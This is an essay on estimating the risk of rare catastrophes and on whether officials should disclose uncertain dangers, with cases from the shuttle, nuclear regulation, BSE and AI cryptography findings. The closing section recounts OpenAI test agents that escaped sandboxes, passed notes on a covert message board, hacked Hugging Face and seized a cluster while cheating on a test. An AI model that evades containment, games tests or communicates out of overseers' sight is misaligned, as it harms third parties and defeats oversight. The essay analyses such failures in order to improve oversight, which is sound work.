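Suppose a system has the same chance of failing, p, every time it runs, and one run doesn't affect the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely, so the record rules out the highest rates. To find the limit, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5 percent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, unless n is small. Any higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing a record with no failures.

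The shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. The formula gives an upper bound of about 12 percent a flight, so the record alone could not rule out a loss rate of one in nine flights. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers were exaggerating to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure.

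Suppose an observer initially thought the two figures were equally likely to be right. After 24 safe flights, the observer can use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities, multiplying each by the chance that all 24 flights would succeed at that level of risk. This gives 0.5 × 0.99²⁴ = 0.393 for the engineers' figure and 0.5 × 0.99999²⁴ = 0.500 for management's. Dividing each result by their sum gives new probabilities of 44 percent for the engineers' figure and 56 percent for management's.

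| | Risk of 1 in 100 a flight | Risk of 1 in 100,000 a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | 79% | 99.98% |
| Observer's probability after 24 safe flights | 44% | 56% |
| Observer's probability after the loss of Challenger | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights | 39% | About 1 in a million |

The 24 flights hardly changed the observer's mind. Lowering the probability that the engineers' figure was right to 5 percent would have taken about 290 safe flights, more than twice as many as the shuttle made before it retired. A single loss was enough to settle which figure was right, because a loss was 1,000 times as likely at the engineers' higher rate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

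Starting from even odds also gave management's figure more credit than the record of earlier rockets supported. Feynman cited a range safety officer's study of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 of which had failed. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An observer who gave the engineers' figure a 90 percent probability based on the rocket record would still have given it 88 percent after 24 safe flights.

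The calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk. But NASA had never launched a shuttle in weather as cold as on the morning of Challenger's last flight. For a launch in those conditions, n was zero, so the record set no upper limit on the risk.

### What testing can demonstrate

An organisation that can't wait for a long record might try to create one by testing. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained why testing can't confirm extremely low failure rates. Their main example was a requirement that critical systems in airliners suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement isn't excessive, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

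Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who initially knows nothing about a program's failure rate, then watches the program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They calculated that the chance of it running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. For even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to about 114 years.

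Engineers who find and fix faults still face this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Earlier research on some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the fix.

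An observer can start with more confidence in a program if it is simple or its designers have a good record. But if the observer wants to be sure the program will run for a million hours without failing, and tests it for only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from that starting belief. Some systems do turn out to be extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes out of service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew the switches were that reliable only because many copies had been in use for a long time.

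In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and thought it still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but there was now doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that judged the results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. For example, a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are much easier to check than air traffic control software.

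### New models and old records

A company with a new product can point to the record of its earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much such a record shows. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of failure. They considered the formula optimistic because it assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and engineers have no good measure of how similar two programs are.

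A new AI model can have abilities that no earlier one had, so the record of earlier models applies only partly to it. The length of a record also depends on what counts as a trial. If people had held ten billion conversations with a model without a catastrophe, the formula for the upper bound would give 3 in ten billion per conversation. But the conversations wouldn't be independent, because they would all involve the same model with the same flaws. If the model would do something terrible only when it had a chance to escape its developer's control, most of the conversations would not have been tests of that behavior.

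The model itself may be a better unit. Suppose companies have released 30 leading models and none has caused a catastrophe. The upper bound is then about 10 percent per model, even if every model is equally informative about the next. To allow for the resets, suppose each model's record counts for half as much with every new release. The whole record can then never count for more than two full trials (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the upper bound never falls below 78 percent. If each model's record instead keeps nine-tenths of its weight with every release, the whole record can count for up to ten trials, and the bound can fall to 26 percent.

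The record can't rule out a 26 percent chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe, but that figure, like the other bounds, is not an estimate of the danger. Anyone who thinks the risk is one in a million must be relying on something other than the record, such as tests of what the model can do or an argument that its safeguards would hold.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

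Any such argument could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed that when an argument puts a risk extremely low, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the risk it calculates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, and the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

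P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but readers who check the report think it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying those two chances gives a one in a million risk of catastrophe from a flawed report. This is nearly all of the total risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

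A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions are for honest errors, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Arguments can go wrong in their calculations, their theory or their model of the situation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age, at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

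The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, relied on a faulty model. On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. It contained two forms of lithium, and they had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fuel for the explosion, much faster than they expected. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died.

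The designers were outstanding physicists who understood the theory and knew what was at stake. In 1946, physicists had also investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. Nielsen is glad that they got the lithium-7 calculation wrong and not the nitrogen one. He fears that advanced AI will speed up the discovery of other dangers that nobody has foreseen. Castle Bravo is only one case, and writers cite it because the prediction failed, so it can't show how often such predictions fail.

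Ord and colleagues also describe a subtler mistake in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The safety case relied, as CERN's later did, on the Earth having survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anybody alive to ask about the risk would be living on one that had survived. They corrected for this and found that the conclusion still held, with the risk below one in a trillion a year.

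The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If the risk given a flawed report were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that this number is very uncertain, but reply that when a report gives an extremely low figure, almost any doubt about it pushes the estimate up. Applying the formula to their own paper, they argue that readers who think it is 90 percent likely to be wrong should still raise a risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

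AI developers can use the formula to decide which safety work to prioritize. A developer might argue that a model has only a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If that argument has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. Refining the one in a million estimate would barely change that total. The developer could reduce the risk more by having independent teams look for flaws in the argument, or by monitoring and containing the model to limit the harm if the argument is wrong. OpenAI had no such monitoring when its models broke into Hugging Face.

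Littlewood and Strigini recommended something similar for software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to get it from a separate system.

### Odds learned from experience

People seldom work through such formulas. They judge a danger partly by what they have seen of it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested how this affects people's choices. They asked 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, to choose between pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half the students read the possible results and their odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each press drew a result from that button's gamble, and the students could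 press as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

One problem resembled a decision about whether to pay for a precaution. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing the buttons. In all six problems, students who learned from experience chose as if rare results, good or bad, mattered less than they did to the others. The difference was statistically significant in five.

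The students neglected the rare result largely because they had seen too few outcomes. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times per problem, and on average 78 percent of students met the rare result less often than its true odds would predict. Other researchers argued that this bad luck in sampling accounted for the whole effect, but *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that it explains only part of it. Giving overseers reliable statistics should correct the neglect if poor samples are the only cause, but may not be enough if people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

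The "rare" results in these experiments had a 2.5 to 20 percent chance of occurring, which makes them far more likely than a catastrophe. Almost nobody's experience includes a true catastrophe, so long experience may make an overseer less worried than a newcomer who has only read the estimates. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular childhood vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen it happen.

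But NASA's working engineers had plenty of experience with the shuttle and were more worried than management. They may have drawn on a different kind of experience. Engineers who examined the parts after flights saw eroded seals and cracked turbine blades, which did not show up in a manager's count of 24 successful flights.

### Counting precursors

Feynman used such damage to estimate the risk from the shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half of that time. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. Feynman could tell from the engine failures alone, without counting any crash, that management's figure was implausible.

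The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this systematically since 1979. Its analysts look for precursors, events that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. By law, plants must report failures of safety equipment and similar events, and inspectors stationed at each plant make such events hard to hide. Analysts use a computer model of the plant to calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if that probability, or the increase in it, is at least 1 in 1,000,000. An event that reaches 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor, which the commission reports to Congress.

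Precursors can reveal a risk that the accident record can't. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years without core damage. The upper bound from that record is about 30 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. In the same period, analysts have found one event with a 1 in 10 chance of leading to core damage and 50 events with a 1 in 1,000 chance each. These add up to 0.15 expected accidents, or 1.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. This estimate is about twenty times lower than the bound, and it is based on 51 events instead of none.

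Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the programme's first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, which implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists ten precursors for 2024, including several emergency generators that for about three months would not have worked properly. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the risk, so a regulator that only counted events would not see that most of the risk came from so few.

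The method has the weakness that Ord and colleagues described. Each probability comes from a model of the plant, and a model can leave out a way for the core to melt. The first models covered only four kinds of initial fault. In 1990 analysts found 28 precursors but set aside 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. Sattison also warns against reading a trend into the reports, because the commission kept changing its methods.

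Counting precursors still answers much of the objection that nobody can measure the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Applying this method to AI would require a steady supply of incident reports and a way to judge how close each incident came to catastrophe. State laws mostly cover actual harm, so they will supply few reports of near misses. Judging how close an incident came is harder still, because engineers can list the pumps and generators that must fail before a reactor melts down, but nobody has a comparable list of what must fail before an AI model escapes its developer's control.

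A developer could start by recording every time a model gets out of a test environment, switches off its monitoring or defeats a safeguard, and sorting the incidents by which other protections were still working. It would also need to record how many times it had run its models under similar conditions, since ten escapes in a million runs would call for a very different response from ten in a thousand.

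## Whether open talk of catastrophe does harm

An AI company that kept a record of its near misses would have to decide who could read it. Overseers of other technologies faced the same decision about worst-case studies and uncertain dangers, and many chose to say little. Some were protecting themselves or their industry, but a conscientious official could also accept some of the arguments for staying quiet.

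Frightening news might cause a panic that does more damage than the danger. An agency that admits to a small risk may lose trust it needs for other work, and lawyers may quote its worst-case study against it in court. Publishing details of a weakness can help attackers. Talk of a remote disaster may draw attention away from harms people are suffering now. The public may also stop listening to warnings if the disaster takes a long time to come.

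These arguments justify different kinds of secrecy. An official who fears attackers has a reason to hide how someone could cause a disaster, while an official who fears panic has a reason to hide that one could happen at all.

### The reactor study that the AEC didn't publish

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. Congress asked for a study of reactor accidents while it was considering the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government helped to cover the liability for a nuclear accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who did the study in 1957, estimated that an extreme accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Experts polled for the study put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor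 per year, although the AEC admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

The law was due to expire in 1967. In 1964, Congressman Chet Holifield asked the AEC to update the study before it requested an extension. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes what happened next. Walker was a historian at the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened its records and placed no restrictions on the book.

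Some officials expected a more comforting result, because engineers had learned a lot about reactors since 1957 and had added safety equipment. But reactors had also grown, and the Brookhaven team modelled one that produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, at least five times as much as the one in the first study. The team had to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out, so it assumed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and a large hole opened in the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and one estimate put the deaths as high as 45,000. The team soon decided to leave out casualty figures, because they were so uncertain and would provoke an emotional reaction.

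AEC staff hoped that a low probability would soften these results. The Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95 percent sure that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor-year. The 3/n rule for a clean record gives the same limit, since 3/1,500 is 1 in 500. The figure was only an upper bound, but it would have sounded alarming, because at that rate 1,000 reactors would have two catastrophes a year. A second method, which relied partly on expert judgement, gave probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

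If the worst accident looked mild, Congress would have little reason to extend the law, but if it looked terrible, opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, would publicise the figures. Clifford Beck, who chaired the AEC's steering committee for the study, suggested a short summary without numbers, followed months later by a technical report that didn't mention liability. Beck also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. Its chairman recommended telling Congress only that the work was incomplete, and perhaps that the consequences appeared "somewhat greater" than in 1957.

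John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, objected. The AEC was considering reactors in cities on the assumption that their safety equipment was reliable, while telling Congress that the industry still needed protection from liability. Palfrey thought the AEC would be asking city residents to bear a risk that it considered too great "for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume", and that holding back the study would make the AEC look even worse.

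Palfrey eventually went along with the majority. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a two-page letter instead of the study.

| | What the AEC's researchers and contractors had worked out | What Seaborg told Congress |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | As many as 45,000, in one estimate | No figure |
| **Contaminated area** | 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres | No figure |
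| **Property damage** | $17 billion | Consequences could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study |
| **Likelihood** | At most 1 in 500 per reactor-year from the operating record, and far lower from expert judgement | More remote than before, but not "nonexistent" |

Walker considers the letter an accurate but delicate summary. But the AEC also hid the work behind the letter. One commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to report on the study. David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy. Palfrey, who had argued for publication, answered that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". That October, in *The Nation*, Pesonen accused the AEC of suppressing the study.

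The AEC had some reason to fear its critics. Wellock describes the 1957 study as the critics' favourite reading, and a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross". But Walker found that opponents had rarely mentioned it in the disputes over reactor sites that made the AEC nervous in the early 1960s. The update was also unlikely to stay secret, because people in the industry and many opponents already knew about it. Walker calls the decision to keep it secret understandable, but "inept as well as ill-advised".

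Walker also thinks that engineers lost little, because the update contained no major technical advance. But in it Brookhaven had assumed that the containment would fail, and AEC officials had objected to that assumption. In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large reactors recognised that a melting core might break through the containment by itself. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then they had counted on containment to work in every case. A public argument in 1965 might have raised the problem sooner.

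The AEC later refused to give the update to Senator Mike Gravel, but agreed to carry out a new study, which grew into the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. It estimated the probability of accidents by tracing how one component's failure could lead to another's. Critics attacked its calculations so fiercely that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. By then the 1965 figures were public too. The antinuclear group WISE International reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, another critic of the industry, forced their release in 1973 with a freedom-of-information request.

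### Britain's reassurances about beef

The AEC concealed a study. The British government was more open about the science of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), but it played down the possible danger to people. BSE is a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed made from animal remains. Officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, and so to pose very little risk to humans.

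On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By the time the official BSE Inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported, more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying, most of them young, according to its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000).

The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". In a passage quoted by emfs.info, a website about electromagnetic fields, the inquiry found that ministers, officials and scientific advisers did not trust the public to be as calm as they were. They feared that the media and dissenting scientists would use any new data to start a food scare or a vaccine scare.

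Phillips described the result as "a campaign of reassurance, if not of sedation" in a lecture printed in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *fst journal* (2001). In the first months after scientists identified BSE, the government allowed no information about it to come out, partly because it feared that foreign buyers would overreact. The buyers didn't overreact, and Phillips thought that, if anything, they had reacted too weakly.

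Reassurance also weakened the precautions. The government had introduced measures to protect people in case BSE could infect them, but it didn't explain this possibility to the people who had to carry out and enforce the measures. The BSE Inquiry found that officials sometimes said beef was safe without mentioning that its safety depended on these measures. A slaughterhouse worker who believed them had less reason to be careful, which could make the beef less safe.

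Officials were slow to act on their own uncertainty as well. Late in 1987, farmers could still send cattle with symptoms of BSE to slaughter for human food. The agriculture ministry realised it didn't know whether this was safe and asked the health department. The department's advisers didn't know either, and decided to set up a working party, which first met in June 1988 and immediately advised destroying the carcasses. Phillips argued that the answer "don't know" should have been enough to settle the matter at least six months earlier.

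Nobody can tell from this case how the public would have responded in 1988 to an honest statement that scientists weren't sure. Defenders of reticence could cite the crisis after the 1996 announcement, which devastated British livestock farming, as proof that the officials were right. But the public was reacting to years of reassurance as well as to the danger, and the inquiry found that people felt betrayed.

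The inquiry found vaccines harder to judge. Manufacturers used material from cattle in some medicines, including vaccines, and experts thought the risk of catching BSE from a vaccine was much smaller than the risk to children if their parents stopped vaccinating them. Officials therefore avoided saying anything that might frighten parents. Phillips accepted that their concern may well have been realistic.

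Whether officials save lives by staying silent about a rare risk depends partly on how likely the public is to find out. Suppose a million children are due for a vaccine that prevents a dangerous illness, and each has a one in ten million chance of catching a fatal disease from the vaccine. If officials disclose this risk, one parent in a hundred will refuse the vaccine. An unvaccinated child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying of the illness, so the refusals will cause about one death, ten times the expected deaths from the vaccine. If officials say nothing and the public finds out, one parent in ten will refuse, and about ten children will die. Silence leads to fewer expected deaths only if the chance of discovery is below one in ten.

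The inquiry chose openness even for vaccines, without making any such calculation. It reasoned that in the long run people will trust what they hear about risk only if they hear the truth, "warts and all". Phillips didn't expect openness to work quickly. A newspaper had recently reported that Whitehall was funding the "hush-hush" production of genetically modified fish, and he suspected that everything in the article was already public.

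The inquiry also recommended that scientific advisers not "water down" their assessment of a risk to avoid alarming the public, as The Independent reported. Softened advice can mislead ministers as well as the public, and officials may then base decisions on a report meant to keep other people calm.

### Fukushima, L'Aquila and plans that could not work

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a parliamentary inquiry and a 2012 statement by the plant's owner, TEPCO, both described a belief that admitting severe accidents were possible would undermine the country's plants. Anyone who holds this belief will find even useful precautions awkward, because a higher sea wall or a more realistic evacuation drill implies that the plant was not safe enough before, and neighbours may ask why it was running. However, both accounts came after the accident, and it is hard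 to tell how much this belief held back safety work and how much cost did.

An organisation that can't admit a disaster is possible may still have to produce a plan for one. The American sociologist Lee Clarke coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but could not work. For example, a town of 60,000 people near a reactor might plan to evacuate everyone by bus. With 100 buses that each carry 50 people and take two hours per round trip, the evacuation would take 24 hours. If radioactive material reached the town in six hours, three-quarters of the residents would still be there. An inspector who checked only that the town had a plan might still approve it.

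A drill, or a count of the buses, would expose the problem, but an organisation that values the plan because it calms people has little reason to test it. In the 1960s the Atomic Industrial Forum argued against research into extreme reactor accidents because, in words quoted by Wellock, "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The industry treated confidence in its safeguards as a reason not to study what would happen if they failed.

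Reassuring the public can carry legal risk, though officials who fear lawsuits may think it safer than warning. Residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila had been reassured before the 2009 earthquake, and trials followed. Experts can mislead people without intending to. Anxious people may hear "We can't predict an earthquake" as "there won't be one", especially if an official adds that there is no cause for alarm. The threat of prosecution might make experts choose their words more carefully, but it might also make them warn about everything or refuse to advise at all.

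These four cases are good evidence of how keeping quiet about a danger goes wrong, but not of how often it does. People investigated them because a disaster happened or a secret came out. If an official kept quiet about a danger that never materialised and nobody found out, no inquiry would record that the silence had spared people needless worry.

### Panic, distraction and false alarms

Research on how people respond to danger avoids some of this bias. Studies of disasters have found that mass panic is rare. Clarke and Caron Chess (2008) drew attention to panic among elites, the people in authority who usually worry about everyone else panicking. An official who expects the public to panic may withhold information people need to protect themselves. The ministers and advisers who dreaded each new finding about BSE were anxious rather than panicking, but their fear of how the public would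 react influenced what they said for years.

Fear can do damage where the danger depends on how people behave. A rumour of weakness can ruin a sound bank, because depositors who withdraw first lose nothing and those who wait may lose a great deal. Bank supervisors therefore have a stronger reason for discretion than nuclear regulators, since public fear doesn't make a reactor more likely to melt down. But this is a reason to keep doubts about a bank from its depositors, not from its board or other supervisors.

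Critics such as Kroll and colleagues worry more that such talk distracts from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested in experiments whether stories of human extinction caused by AI make people less concerned about those harms, and found that they did not. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the critics' worry about ordinary readers. It doesn't settle whether legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem when they take up another.

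The argument about false alarms has better support. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were common. People there may have learned to ignore the warnings.

Rare catastrophes make this problem worse, because most warnings about them will be false, even from a good warning system. Suppose a system detects 90 percent of disasters and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the years without one. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, about 15 percent of the warnings will be right. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than 2 percent will be. An overseer can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before warning, but will then miss more disasters.

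But a tornado warning is an instruction to take shelter immediately, and people who do so waste their time if no tornado comes. Much open talk about catastrophe doesn't call for immediate action. A regulator who announces that a type of reactor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe accident each year isn't predicting one, and a quiet year doesn't prove the estimate wrong. The tornado study is therefore a reason to be sparing with urgent calls to action and predictions with a date, but a much weaker reason to withhold an estimate, although some listeners will treat any frightening number as a prediction.

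A regulator that publishes an estimate can also say what evidence would raise or lower it. A later revision then needn't look like an admission of error. This would have suited BSE, where the theory that the disease would behave like scrapie became less convincing over several years while the official message stayed much the same.

### Announcing a danger without explaining how to cause it

The risk of helping attackers is the only argument for secrecy that has little to do with how the public reacts. It didn't apply to the AEC's figures for deaths and contaminated land, because they wouldn't have shown anyone how to cause an accident. But a full description of a computer security flaw can give an attacker most of what they need.

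On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement about such a case. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings did not immediately threaten the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

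The warning is useful even without those details, because organisations can already respond by switching to the newer standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The warning is more believable because they are going to considerable trouble to act on it themselves.

Because the method is secret, an organisation with many old systems can't tell which to convert first. Attackers also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, although finding them would presumably require difficult mathematics. The companies argue that laboratories outside America are also doing research, so silence would not have hidden the weaknesses for good and would have left defenders with less time.

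Anthropic had been more open in July, when no system in use was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Other cryptographers could check the work and learn from it. The two announcements suggest a workable rule of disclosing the danger in both cases but withholding the method while attackers could use it against real systems.

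The public warnings in the days before the joint statement were less orderly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week that began with Anthropic announcing a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency, citing private information from AI companies, urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster, and eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the agency and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Rumours also circulated that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption.

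Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday, an unnamed US official was assuring people they didn't need to hoard food.

Supporters of reticence could cite the market falls as harm from open talk, and people who sold at the bottom may have lost money needlessly. But selling was reasonable for investors who owned an asset that depended on cryptography and couldn't find out whether the weakness affected it. Caputo and colleagues report no hoarding and no runs on banks. The confusion seems to have come from separate, partly conflicting announcements, and a single clear statement at the start of the week might have caused less of it.

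To issue a single statement, the companies and the government must agree on it beforehand, which gives them a chance to protect themselves as well as the public. The AEC also consulted widely before deciding what to disclose, but only within the industry. In the cryptography case, the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates, which the companies are withholding. An independent reviewer with access to the dates could confirm or dispute the claim without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

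## Whether AI's overseers are failing in these ways now

The companies behind the cryptography warning withheld the dates of their discoveries. OpenAI was more open about an earlier event, in which AI agents it was testing attacked another company. It published a timeline of the attack and of the warnings its staff received beforehand, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI's overseers knew with what they did.

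### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents got around these limits in May 2026. They used shared internal software as an improvised message board to leave notes for one another, and they reached the internet without permission.

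In July, OpenAI gave agents a very hard test of hacking ability. Some looked for the answers outside the sandbox and shared what they found on the message board. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The main attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

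No human told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating, and that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores. A few agents recognised that it was wrong and refused to join in.

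### The warnings that OpenAI's staff received

The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the problems in July did not know about the message board. |
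| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. | On-call staff decided that the test could continue. |
| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had knocked out the shared software. | Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the software and let the tests resume. |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of login credentials. | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face. |

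In early July, OpenAI staff found a fault, repaired it and carried on, much as NASA staff did with the O-rings. But NASA's booster team knew the history of the damage and came to accept it over several years, while the people who rebuilt OpenAI's software didn't know what another team had seen in May. That is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the team in May was afraid to speak.

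The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse. The staff on call knew agents were moving through the network and had two weeks to act before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alerts, but that was a reason to watch the test more closely.

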